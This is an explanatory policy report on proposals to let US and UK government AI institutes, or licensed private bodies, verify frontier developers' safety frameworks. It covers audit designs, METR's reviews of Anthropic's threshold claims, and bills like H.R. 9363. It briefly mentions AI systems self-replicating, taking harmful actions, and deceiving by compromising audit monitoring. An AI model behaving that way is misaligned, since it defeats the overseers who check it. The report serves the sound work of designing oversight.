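# Proposals to Give Government AI Institutes a Mandate to Verify Developers' Safety Frameworks

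## What government AI institutes do now and what a mandate would add

A safety framework is a document in which an AI developer states which severe risks it tests its models for, which results it will count as dangerous, and what it will do if it finds them. Most companies that publish one are frontier developers, which train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The United States and Britain each have a government AI institute that evaluates advanced models, and both institutes get access by agreement with the developers. Neither is responsible for checking whether a developer keeps the promises in its framework.

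A verification mandate would give an organisation the legal duty and power to check a developer's claims about its framework. The checker could be one of the existing institutes or a private firm working under a government licence. Proposals also differ on what should happen when the checker finds that a developer has broken a promise, and some people oppose any statute.

### What a framework contains and who judges it

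At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen AI companies agreed to publish safety frameworks, and four more joined later. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, counts twelve companies that had published one by December 2025, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI. When METR first did the survey, in August 2024, every framework it studied relied on capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which the developer starts to treat a model as dangerous. Typical thresholds concern a model's ability to help make biological weapons, help with cyberattacks, copy itself and keep running without human help, or automate AI research.

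METR (2025) also summarised how a developer uses test results to make decisions under one such framework. The developer compares the results of its risk assessment with a set of risk tiers. It weighs how well its safeguards work against the risk it has measured, and adds a safety margin that depends on how uncertain the results are. It goes ahead with development, release or use only if it deems the remaining risk acceptable. An independent outside assessment "may inform" the decision but is not required. The procedure therefore leaves a fair amount to the company's judgement, including how wide the margin should be and how much risk is acceptable.

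Recent model releases crossed developers' thresholds for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, which triggered stronger security and tighter limits on use, according to *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025). These protections cost money and can delay a product, so a developer has a commercial interest in the answer when it decides whether its model has reached a threshold.

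The decision is left to the developer mostly because nobody else is in a position to make it. The developer has the model first, along with the test logs and much of the relevant expertise. When the British government founded its institute, it wrote in *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) that most evaluations of the most advanced systems took place inside the companies, and that neither governments nor other outsiders could verify the results. Three years later, the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) still described safety claims as resting entirely on the companies' own evaluations or on assessors the companies had picked. That slightly overstates the case, since government institutes also test models, though for a different purpose from checking a framework. Some of the danger also arises before release. *How frontier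 AI companies could implement an internal audit function* lists misuse by insiders, theft of the model and harmful actions by the system itself, all of which can happen while the model is still in-house.

"Checking a framework" can mean three different things. Suppose a developer promises in its framework to test before every release whether the model can help with biological weapons, and to apply stronger safeguards to any model that scores above a set mark.

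- Adherence is whether the developer did what it promised: ran the test, on time, on the version it released.
- A threshold determination is the developer's finding that the model did or did not reach the mark.
- Adequacy is whether the mark is in the right place and whether the safeguards would stop a determined attacker.

A developer can adhere perfectly to an inadequate framework. It can also run every promised test and still misread the results.

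### The US institute

The Biden administration set up the US AI Safety Institute in 2023 inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's standards agency. The institute announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024 and later renegotiated them to fit the Trump administration's priorities, as MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI* recounts. The Trump administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025. In April 2026 the government hired a director and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, leaving the head of NIST as acting director. By November the center had a third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), and had stopped publishing its research. Two former officials,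 speaking anonymously, said the center's officials had also been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026). Proposals written before the latest name change call the body CAISI.

In May 2026 CAISI added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. It focuses mainly on national security. Developers often give it versions of a model with the safeguards reduced or removed, so that evaluators can see what the model can do when unrestricted. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings, and experts from other agencies can take part.

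The developer mostly decides what happens after a worrying result. In its announcement, NIST describes CAISI as industry's "primary point of contact" in the government and says that the agreements drive "voluntary product improvements". This is plainly not a regulator's role, though NIST does not say so outright there. The White House has its own voluntary framework for testing frontier models, separate from the developers' safety frameworks. It finalized the text in August 2026 but had not released it a month later, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

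### The British institute

Britain was more explicit from the start about the limits of its institute's role. The founding paper of November 2023 states that the institute "is not a regulator and will not determine government regulation". The institute would not declare any system "safe" or be responsible for release decisions. A few months later, the AI Safety Institute (2024) repeated the point in an account of its evaluations, calling itself "a secondary check" on top of the developers' work. It gives developers feedback but does not vouch for the accuracy of that feedback.

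The institute has since become the AI Security Institute (AISI). According to its government page, it began in the science department and is now part of the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister. Developers give it access voluntarily, as they do with CAISI. Anthropic and OpenAI reported in October 2025 that they were working with both institutes to test and strengthen their safeguards (Whittaker, *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security*). AISI also has a research memorandum with Google DeepMind.

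In 2024 the institute set out four ways of testing a model:

- Automated question sets give a broad but shallow picture of what the model knows.
- In red-teaming, experts spend time with the model and try to break its safeguards.
- Uplift studies measure how much a model helps a would-be attacker, compared with existing tools such as a web search.
- Agent evaluations look at systems that plan and act over longer periods with tools such as a browser.

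The institute's tests covered chemical and biological misuse, cyberattacks, effects on society, autonomous systems, and the strength of safeguards. It could not test everything, so it chose models by rough estimates of risk, based on the computing power used in training and how widely available the models would be. It kept the details of its methods confidential so that nobody could game the tests, and planned to publish only some of the results.

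The AI Security Institute recently compared open models, which anyone can download, with closed ones on cyber tasks. It found that two leading open models performed about as well as frontier closed models released four to seven months earlier. This finding is useful to a government, but it doesn't show whether any developer ran the tests its framework promised or was right to place a model below a threshold. The institute also shares results with the companies, and the UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* credits the results with strengthening safeguards and helping developers make "risk‑aware deployment decisions". The institute can therefore influence a release, though the developer still makes the final decision.

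In their public statements, British ministers have been gradually moving away from a purely voluntary system. In August 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, defended voluntary testing but declined to rule out legislation (eWeek, *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents*, 2026). By October he was saying "We will legislate wherever necessary" (Narayan, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, 2026). On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for international agreement on four guardrails, one of which is that independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). Burnham did not say who the experts would be or what power they would have. For now the government is asking companies to be transparent and offering them AISI's help with independent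 evaluation.

### A scale of possible mandates

"Independent experts can check" could mean several quite different things. Take the developer with the biological weapons test again, and suppose it announces that its new model scored below the mark and releases it. A public body, or a private one acting under public authority, could have any of these mandates:

1. **Commenting on the framework.** The body reads the published document and gives an opinion, for instance that the mark is too high or the wording too vague to hold anyone to. It needs no access to the company, and the company can ignore it.
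2. **Checking adherence.** The body finds out whether the developer ran the test before release, on the right version, and followed its own procedure for acting on the result. For this it needs internal records, which the developer may not want to show.
3. **Checking the threshold determination.** The body goes through the evidence behind the score, or tests the model itself, and decides whether "below the mark" was a fair conclusion. This takes access to the model and people who understand the science.
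4. **Certification.** The body makes a formal finding that the developer meets a requirement, and the law may attach consequences to the finding, such as some protection from lawsuits. A mistake now affects other people's legal rights.
5. **Stopping a release.** The body can forbid or delay the release of a model, whatever the developer has concluded.

CAISI and AISI already do much of the technical work that the third mandate calls for. They lack the duty to compare their results with the developer's own threshold and state whether the developer's assessment was correct, and the power to demand the evidence. They are further from the second mandate, even though it sounds more modest, because testing a model does not show whether a company followed its own procedure.

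California's frontier AI law adopts a version of the middle of the scale. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and eleven others, 2026), written for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, describes the approach behind the law. Companies design their own risk practices and disclose the evidence for them, and government bodies have the power to verify the companies' claims. Government therefore does not have to write detailed safety rules for a technology that keeps changing. However, the companies' practices may be inadequate, because if a checker only compares conduct with promises, a developer can pass more easily by promising less.

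A checker could also judge adequacy, at any point on the scale, but this gets harder as the finding carries more weight. An opinion that some safeguards look thin would do little harm if it were wrong, but certifying that safeguards are good enough is harder to justify. AISI wrote in its letter to Burnham that there is "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques will be adequate for substantially more capable systems, as quoted in The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). A body that certified safeguards for such systems as adequate would be vouching for something that AISI thinks nobody can yet show. Certifying that a developer follows its own framework is a narrower task and avoids that problem.

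A government could adopt these mandates in any order. It could test models itself and block dangerous ones without reviewing developers' safety frameworks, or it could give an inspector full access to company records but no power over releases.

There are four positions on these choices. The first is to write CAISI into law but keep its evaluations voluntary. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that the House Science Committee voted unanimously in June 2026 for a bill to put the center into statute. The second is for government to license private bodies, called independent verification organizations, to assess developers' frameworks and safeguards. The third, more forceful position is for government to test the models itself, with the power to block a release. The fourth is to reject all of these and continue voluntary commitments without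 a statute, which is close to the "tremendous self-policing" that President Trump asked of AI companies in September 2026.

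## What checking a framework involves

Any public or private body that checks a framework has to decide what evidence to ask for, how sure it needs to be, and what form its finding should take. The answers depend on whether it is checking adherence, threshold determinations or adequacy.

In this invented example, a developer's framework promises a test before any employee uses a new model. People with no training in biology will try to complete a laboratory task with the model's help, and the developer will treat the model as dangerous if more than 30% of them succeed. It recruits 134 novices, and 36 of them (27%) succeed. With so few people, the result is imprecise, and the 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true success rates that fit the data, runs from 20% to 35%. The developer declares that the model has not crossed the threshold and gives it to its staff.

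### Did the developer do what it promised?

This question is about events, so the evidence is mostly records. The verifier needs the date the test finished, the date the first employee got access, the version numbers of the model tested and the model handed out, and a record of who made the decision and why. If these records show that the developer ran the right test at the right time and compared the result with its own threshold, it followed its framework. If the access logs instead showed an engineer using the model nine days before the test finished, the developer would have broken its promise, even with the same 27% result.

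Some records are much more useful than others. Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, sort the evidence into four tiers:

- Structural sources, such as organisation charts and board minutes, describe how the company means to govern itself.
- Procedural sources, such as process documents and approval emails, help a reviewer see whether a procedure exists and who signed off.
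- Operational sources, such as staff interviews and sitting in on meetings, give a view of how people actually work.
- Technical sources include test results, system logs and access to the model.

Board minutes might confirm that the invented developer has a policy of testing first, but finding the engineer would require system logs. The deeper tiers also cost more and expose more of the company's secrets. Interviews can reveal things that nobody wrote down, though Homewood and colleagues warn that employees may hold back because they fear retaliation or legal trouble, or stand to gain from a launch.

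If a commitment is specific, the institute only has to judge whether the developer did what it promised. The finding can list the commitments and grade each one pass or fail, possibly with a middle grade for partial compliance.

Lapses of this sort can happen without bad faith. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the automated filters that screen for dangerous content. It revised its assessment of chemical and biological risk as a result, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post on the disclosure. A verifier comparing logs with commitments would look for gaps like this.

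### Was the model really below the threshold?

The measured rate of 27% is below the 30% threshold, but the interval extends above it. Whether the developer was right therefore depends on a rule that its framework does not contain. If only the measured rate counts, the developer was right. If the developer has to show that the true rate is below 30%, the whole interval must be below 30%, which would have required 29 or fewer successes among the 134 novices. Someone with no prior view of the true rate would conclude from this result that it has a little over a one in five chance of exceeding 30%. Statistics can't settle whether that chance is acceptable, because the answer depends on a judgement about who should bear the uncertainty.

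Besides the score, the verifier needs the raw results, the instructions the novices received, how long they had, whether the developer had switched off the model's safeguards for the test, and whether it had discarded any earlier runs. The verifier may also want to repeat the test, but a repeat can be inconclusive. If a fresh group of the same size scored 32%, that would not show that the developer had cheated or made a mistake, since two such results could easily come from the same true rate. The developer would have needed about 900 novices to get an interval around a measured 27% that stays below 30%.

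So the finding can't always be "right" or "wrong". In the example, the evidence does not establish whether the model is above or below the threshold. A law that attached consequences to the finding would have to specify what happens in that case.

### Is the threshold in the right place?

A verifier could accept everything so far and still object to the 30%, because the developer's threshold doesn't account for how many novices would succeed without the model. If 25% succeed at the same task with only a web search, the model adds very little. If only 2% do, the model helps many people succeed who would otherwise have failed, and 30% looks far too lenient. The verifier could also question whether the task resembles a real attack, whether help to trained biologists matters more than help to novices, and whether the safeguards for dangerous models would stop a determined person.

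The evidence for these points comes largely from outside the company: research on how attacks happen, comparisons with other developers, and attempts by skilled attackers to get round the safeguards. The standard has to come from outside too. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that auditors judge a company against its own policies, the applicable regulations and the industry's best practice. This gives auditors criteria to apply, but the best practice in a young industry may not be good enough. Homewood and colleagues deliberately leave adequacy to a separate kind of review.

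An adequacy finding is thus more like an expert opinion, with reasons and a stated degree of confidence, than a pass or a fail. For the invented developer, the finding might be that the threshold should be 10%. The developer would then have kept its promise, failed to show that its model was below its threshold, and chosen a poor threshold.

### Promises too vague to check

The framework might also commit the developer to apply "appropriate safeguards" to any model above the threshold. A verifier can find out which safeguards the developer applied, but not whether they fulfill the commitment, because no set of safeguards, however thin, would plainly break it. If the verifier used its own standard for what is appropriate, it would be judging whether the safeguards are adequate while claiming to check only whether the developer followed the framework.

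Real frameworks have contained this kind of wording. Homewood and colleagues cite Anthropic's statement that it "may also solicit external expert input" before final decisions, which the company satisfies whether or not it consults anyone. They also cite Google DeepMind's statement that it expected its concrete security measures to change substantially, and an early framework in which OpenAI called its risk thresholds speculative. They think a review of such commitments could become a box-ticking exercise.

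The simplest remedy they propose is to rewrite optional promises as if-then commitments. To let a verifier check every part of its promise, the hypothetical developer could write that if more than 30% of novices succeed, or if the interval extends above 30%, nobody outside the testing team will use the model until its filters block a fixed share of a fixed set of dangerous requests.

A developer can also leave the framework as it is and translate it into controls, which are specific practices a reviewer can look for. Homewood and colleagues give the example of a commitment to keep a safety case accurate after a model's release. (A safety case is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe.) Controls for this commitment include naming two people to monitor the safety case, reviewing the threats every quarter and holding a meeting after each release. The reviewer then tests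 a random selection of controls. Another method is to grade each process on a five-step maturity scale, from improvised to fully optimised, and count the company as compliant when it reaches a target level, often the third.

Controls make a review more objective, but they don't remove the need for judgment. A company could hold every meeting its controls require and still have an inaccurate safety case. Because the company, or a firm it hires, writes the controls, somebody has to judge whether they capture the original promise. Controls can also be expensive to design and too rigid when new risks appear. A cheaper safeguard in the same paper is to make reviewers list the commitments they found too vague to assess, so the developer can fix them in the next version.

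Precise wording also gives a developer more commitments that it can be found to have broken. A company that expects a public grade for adherence therefore has a reason to stay vague unless someone else sets a minimum level of detail. Ziosi and the other Carnegie writers note that how detailed frameworks should be is still to be decided as California carries out its law.

### Designs for reviews and audits

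Homewood and colleagues wrote about reviews that a company commissions voluntarily, as Anthropic and the Emirati company G42 had already promised to do. Their designs range from minimalist to comprehensive. In the minimalist version, one of the Big Four accounting firms reads structural documents and grades the framework as written. The company announces that a review took place and delays nothing, whatever the result. In the comprehensive version, an accounting firm works with specialists every year, uses all four tiers of evidence and checks a full set of controls. The company publishes a summary and delays certain actions until it complies in key areas.

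The minimalist review would probably pass the hypothetical developer even if the engineer had started nine days early, because nobody would look at the logs. The review would reassure outsiders somewhat, but they would learn very little from it.

Accounting firms are paired with specialist evaluators such as METR because accountants have long experience of compliance reviews but know little about frontier AI, while the reverse is true of the evaluators. Homewood and colleagues do not estimate the cost of any of their designs, but they list the fees, the time of managers and lawyers, and the burden on smaller companies, for which even a modest review could be too expensive.

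Brundage and colleagues do give prices, and their proposal is wider. Their auditors would verify a company's claims and also judge its practices against outside standards. They would examine the company as a whole, because a finding that is true of one model can mislead people about everything else. The audited version may differ from the one customers use, for example, or staff may have an internal model with fewer restrictions. The paper sets out four levels of assurance:

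| Level | Duration | What an audit can detect | What it can miss | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited | A few weeks to a few months | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–600,000 |
| Moderate | Months | Sloppy practice; cherry-picked test results; departures from policy in the areas examined | Problems in areas not sampled; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
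| High | Several years | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Deception that also compromises the monitoring | Several million dollars a year |
| Very high | Continuous | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

Brundage and colleagues describe the costs as loose estimates with very high uncertainty. In January 2026 they thought only the limited level was achievable immediately. They expected the moderate level to become feasible by the middle of the year, given some investment, and the two highest in 2027 at the earliest. In one of their sample conclusions for a moderate audit, the auditor has reproduced the company's tests and confirmed that the company followed its release procedure. For the invented developer, an audit of this kind is about the least that would answer the questions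 of adherence and the 27%, because a limited audit would rely too much on the company's own account.

### How METR checked Anthropic's threshold

METR has reviewed Anthropic's claims several times. Brundage and colleagues count one of the earliest reviews, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), among the first audits at the limited level. Anthropic gave METR redacted and unredacted drafts of its report for that review. The 2026 reviews dealt with a harder subject, how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research.

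Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, contains a threshold for AI progress accelerated by automated research, which *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes. To meet it, Anthropic must "observe or expect" a doubling of the baseline pace of improvement in AI capabilities, so that one year brings two years' worth of progress. It must also be plausible that automated research accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must look likely to accelerate further. The baseline includes both the pace Anthropic would expect without much help from AI and the fastest sustained pace it has seen without such help. Anthropic would also meet the threshold if it had a model that could replace all of its researchers and engineers at a competitive cost.

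In May METR (2026) published a review of Anthropic's February risk report. METR agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research was very low, but found that Anthropic's evidence did not establish this. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR criticised the survey's small sample and the framing of its questions, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own evaluations of the model, and would probably have disagreed based on the report alone. A pass or fail verdict would have left out most of these findings.

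The next risk report, in August, involved a closer judgement. In the public version, Anthropic acknowledged a marked speed-up from AI but put it at less than a doubling. METR also saw the private version. Brinsa (2026) recounts in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic's central estimate there was just under two. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's own indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

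In November, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Zinner adds that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not. Much like the invented 27%, this is an estimate just under the threshold with a range of uncertainty that extends past it. METR could say that Anthropic had sounded too sure, but not that it was wrong.

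In October, METR also made its own estimate of how fast Anthropic is improving its models. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR took no payment for the work, which occupied about two and a half full-time staff for eleven weeks and included about fifteen interviews. The team had internal benchmark scores, including scores for unreleased models, and data on computing power and headcount, but it did not test the unreleased models itself.

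Its main measure was Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. Scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. As Brinsa points out, that interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowered the figure to 1.4. Overall, METR judged that progress was about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and said that 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised it. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current speed-up.

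Outsiders can't fully check that judgement. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic, which could redact non-public information under the terms of access, removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the project and had not seen the unredacted report, was more definite. Writing in a personal capacity in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Cotra concluded from the public version and Anthropic's policy that the company had already crossed the threshold.

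Anthropic then announced that it had met the threshold, but on different grounds. In a 10 November filing for its stock market listing, it based this on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". A day earlier, it had written in the documentation for Claude Mythos 5.2 that it did not think that model had met the threshold, though it called the assessment uncertain. Zinner notes that both statements can be true, since one concerns a single model and the other concerns the direction of the company's research.

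It makes sense to let expectations count because benchmark trends lag behind the research that produces them, so a company that waits for proof may act too late. But an expectation is harder to verify than a test result because a verifier cannot rerun it. The verifier would need the company's forecasts, the dates staff made them, and some record of how accurate earlier forecasts were. Anthropic did not identify the future models in its filing or state how much acceleration it expected and when, and it had METR leave out forecasts for future models, among other material.

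Zinner also writes that, at the threshold, Anthropic plans to record critical AI development work and use AI to look for security threats and worrying behaviour by staff or AI systems. The company aims to make its own testing better at finding ways round its safeguards than all the participants in its bug-bounty programmes combined. An adherence check could test much of this, but it could not hold Anthropic to the stricter measures that the company recommends for the whole industry, because Anthropic states in the policy that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

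## Writing the US institute into law as a voluntary evaluator

No statute created the US institute, so an administration can rename it, redirect it or close it without asking Congress. Since 2024, legislators from both parties have introduced bills to establish it in law. Under all of these bills, companies would choose whether to cooperate, and the institute would have no power over a developer that refused.

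### The 2024 bills

In April 2024, Senators Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Todd Young, a Republican, introduced the Future of AI Innovation Act. It would have written the AI Safety Institute into law and had it help companies and agencies develop voluntary best practices for assessing AI. In September, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Ted Lieu, a Democrat, introduced a House bill, the *AI Advancement and Reliability Act of 2024* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2024). It stated more explicitly that companies would not have to share data and that no level of government could use the data they did share to regulate them.

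The bills had unusually broad support. The Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), a trade association, and Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, organised letters to Congress, including one in October that urged congressional leaders to combine the two bills and pass them by the end of the year (ITI and ARI, 2024). More than 60 organisations signed the October letter, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, as well as groups that campaign on AI risk, such as Encode Justice and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund. The signatories asked for an institute that would do research and test models before release. They neither requested nor opposed a power to compel companies.

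Both bills got through committee on voice votes but lapsed when that Congress ended. Ted Cruz, then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, complained that the Senate bill "codifies a radical AI Safety Institute", MeriTalk reported. The sponsors had hoped to attach it to the annual defence policy bill. Cruz and a few other Senate Republicans pushed back, and it stayed out, according to Axios' *Senators revive bipartisan AI innovation bill* (2026).

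Cantwell and Young reintroduced their bill in February 2026, and it went to the Commerce Committee, which Cruz now chairs. The sponsors' description of the bill has changed more than its design. Senator Young's office (2026) presented the new version as reflecting President Trump's AI Action Plan and CAISI's "pro-innovation rebranding". In *Opening Statement of Chairman Brian Babin at Full Committee Markup*, the House science committee's chairman made a similar case for a new bill from Obernolte, tying it to cybersecurity and competition with China.

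### What H.R. 9363 would do

Obernolte introduced that bill, the AI Security and Innovation Act (H.R. 9363), on 18 June 2026 with one Democratic and three Republican cosponsors. The House Science Committee worked from a revised text, its *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026). The revised text would establish a Center for AI Security and Innovation inside NIST, and the center would keep the initials CAISI.

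The center's director would set up a process for voluntary agreements with companies, under which the center would evaluate models for risks to national or economic security, including cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. It could do so in classified settings. CAISI already does roughly this. A separate clause, which does not mention agreements, requires the center to evaluate models from American companies and from foreign adversaries. So even without an agreement, the center could test a model that anyone can buy or download.

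The center would also help NIST's laboratories develop standards for testing and securing AI, and would assess whether companies were voluntarily adopting them. This assessment is the closest the bill comes to checking whether developers follow their own safety frameworks, but it would compare companies with NIST's guidance instead. NIST could narrow the gap by writing a standard under which developers document how they follow their frameworks, though the center would still see only the documents that companies chose to share.

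Under the bill, the director "may" release any evaluation but does not have to. NIST's internal review procedures apply as far as the director finds them practicable. This permission does not explicitly cover the assessments of whether companies adopt standards, but nothing in the bill forbids releasing them.

The protections for companies are much firmer. Information a company shares with the center would be exempt from the Freedom of Information Act, which lets the public request federal records. The center could not make it public without the company's consent, and no federal, state, local or tribal government could use it "to regulate an activity of such covered entity related to such information". The director would have no regulatory, rule-making or enforcement authority.

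The bar on regulatory use does more than keep the center itself out of regulation. Suppose a state law requires a developer to report certain test results, and the developer also gives them to the center. Read literally, the bar might stop the state from acting on those results, though a court could well read it as covering only copies that came through the center. The first draft of the bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), included a clause preserving existing duties to report information to government. The committee's text omits that clause, which would have helped the state's case without settling the question.

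Congress could revisit the center's powers after a study by the Secretary of Commerce or when the section expires. The Secretary may, but need not, study whether to move the center to another agency of the department or make it an agency in its own right, and whether it needs more authority. Any study would go to the relevant House and Senate committees within 30 days. The whole section expires five years after enactment, a year sooner than in the 2024 House bill. Although the bill is meant to make the center permanent, Congress would then have to renew the section or let the center's statutory basis lapse.

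The House Science Committee approved the bill on 25 June by 29 votes to none. Its record of the meeting lists three additions, which concern standards for AI agents, research into explaining how models work, and trends in AI systems that do AI research autonomously. Members put off disputes over the center's budget and a cap on expert hires. Roll Call reported that Obernolte expected better answers by the time the bill was ready for the full House. In August, Modern Action, a website that tracks legislation, still listed the committee vote as the latest action. Unless both chambers pass the bill before this Congress ends in early January 2027, the sponsors will have to start again.

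### If the center found that a developer was wrong

Suppose the invented developer, which measured a 27% success rate and declared its model below the 30% threshold, lends the center a copy of the model without safeguards under a voluntary agreement. The center repeats the test with 134 new novices, and 60 of them (45%) succeed. The 95% confidence interval is 37% to 53%, well above the threshold. Chance alone would rarely produce two results this far apart, so either the tests differed or the developer's result was very inaccurate. In both cases, the center has evidence against the developer's claim.

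The institute could tell the company what it found, as CAISI does now. It could also tell the White House, because the bill lets the director send assessments directly to the National Security Council and the Office of Science and Technology Policy. The consent rule would not prevent this, since it applies only to making information public. Officials in those offices could put pressure on the developer, but neither office is a regulator.

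Telling the public would be harder. The director may publish evaluations but may not release what the company provided without the company's consent. The 45% is the center's own measurement, but it was taken on the company's model, and the bill does not settle whether that makes it the company's information. A cautious government lawyer would probably ask for consent, and the company might have insisted on a veto in its agreement anyway.

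If the developer had already released the model, the center could avoid the problem by testing the public version as an ordinary customer and publishing the result without asking the developer. But the public version has its safeguards switched on, so a low score might only mean that the safeguards work, and would be weak evidence about whether the underlying model had crossed the threshold. A high score would be striking, but the developer could still say that the center had not repeated the developer's own test.

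The House bill does not forbid the center from sending its finding to an enforcer, such as a state that penalises false statements about safety frameworks. But this might achieve very little because of the bar on regulatory use. The state could argue that punishing a false statement is different from regulating an activity. The company would dispute this, and a court would have to decide because the bill does not define "regulate". The state would be safer gathering its own evidence under its own law, if it had the power to.

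The center would be even less able to check adherence. It would need the access logs to find out that an engineer had started using the model before the test finished, and it could not demand them. A developer that knew about the lapse would have little reason to volunteer the logs.

Anthropic redacted most of the best evidence from METR's assessment, but METR could still publish its overall judgement. H.R. 9363 would give every company similar control over its information by statute, and it does not clearly guarantee that the center could publish a conclusion drawn from that information. The committee's addition on autonomous AI research makes this a practical concern, because the best evidence on that subject is inside the companies.

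### The supporters' answer

Supporters mostly present the center as a place for government and industry to work out how to measure AI systems properly, rather than as a way to catch companies breaking promises. When the House committee debated the 2024 bill, its senior Democrat, Zoe Lofgren, said that the science behind AI safety was in its infancy and that meaningful governance depended on being able to measure risk (Hendrix, 2024, *Nine AI Bills Pass US House Science, Space and Technology Committee*). This view has considerable merit, because the hypothetical developer's 27% and the center's 45% could both be honest results from slightly different tests, and an enforcer with full legal powers would be no better than a voluntary evaluator at telling which one to believe.

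The terms are voluntary in order to build trust. Obernolte stressed in the same debate that the center's standards would be "both voluntary and consensus based", with advice from a large consortium of companies, researchers and others. The July 2024 letter, which the Federation of American Scientists (2024) helped to organise, argued that a statutory basis would ensure that companies of all sizes kept a voice in developing standards. The confidentiality terms fit the same approach, because a developer that lends the government an unrestricted model may be handing over evidence against itself, and a promise that no regulator will use that evidence removes one reason to refuse. How much companies would hold back without the promise is an empirical question that the bill's text can't settle.

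Supporters also argue that this approach is quick. ITI and ARI pointed out in 2024 that the institute's work was already under way, and warned that delay could let other countries write the rules. Frank Lucas, who then chaired the House committee, recommended its AI bills partly because they "don't impose regulations and burdensome requirements". A voluntary center can start work without first writing rules or fighting companies in court, but passing the law has been slow. The signatories wanted a law before the end of 2024, and the sponsors were still trying to pass one in 2026.

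Some supporters see codification as a first step. The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, praised the 2026 Senate bill's standards and testing infrastructure in a statement released with the bill, and asked Congress to follow up with legislation on AI's effects on workers and families (Senator Young's office, *Future of AI Innovation*, 2026). Support for a voluntary center is therefore not good evidence that a group opposes stronger laws.

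### The critics' reply

The Future of Life Institute's *FAIIA/AIARA Comparison Table* (2024) compares the two original bills line by line. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from advanced technology, welcomed much of their content but thought that relying on voluntary cooperation for standards and testing would probably limit what either body could achieve. This problem is worst for verification, because the developer with the most to hide has the most reason to refuse, and outsiders cannot tell whether a refusal reflects a bad test result or ordinary caution about trade secrets.

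The Future of Life Institute thought it appropriate to exempt company information from public records requests as long as companies were sharing it voluntarily. But it wanted an exception to the Senate bill's rule that only the company and the government institute could see confidential material, so that the government institute could alert the defence and homeland security departments to a threat. H.R. 9363 partly addresses this by restricting public disclosure rather than disclosure within government, and by requiring the director to consult both departments and the intelligence agencies.

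The U.S. Senate's current bill, the *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), lets the company decide which of its material is confidential, and only the company and the center may see that material. Other agencies and the public may get "aggregated, deidentified information". The Future of Life Institute had warned in 2024 that readers could take "deidentified" to exclude model names and version numbers, and asked Congress to limit the term to the removal of users' personal data. Under the broader reading, the center could report, for example, that a model had scored 45% on a test of help with biological weapons, but it could not name the developer whose public claim was wrong. That would make the finding almost useless as verification.

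Critics and supporters could probably agree on a center with no enforcement powers. The harder question is whether other enforcers should be able to use its evidence. Congress could keep the center from becoming a regulator and still let it publish a short conclusion about a developer's threshold claim without the developer's consent, or let enforcers use its evidence when a company has knowingly misled the public. Either change would make the center more useful as a verifier but would also give companies a new reason to be careful about what they share with it.

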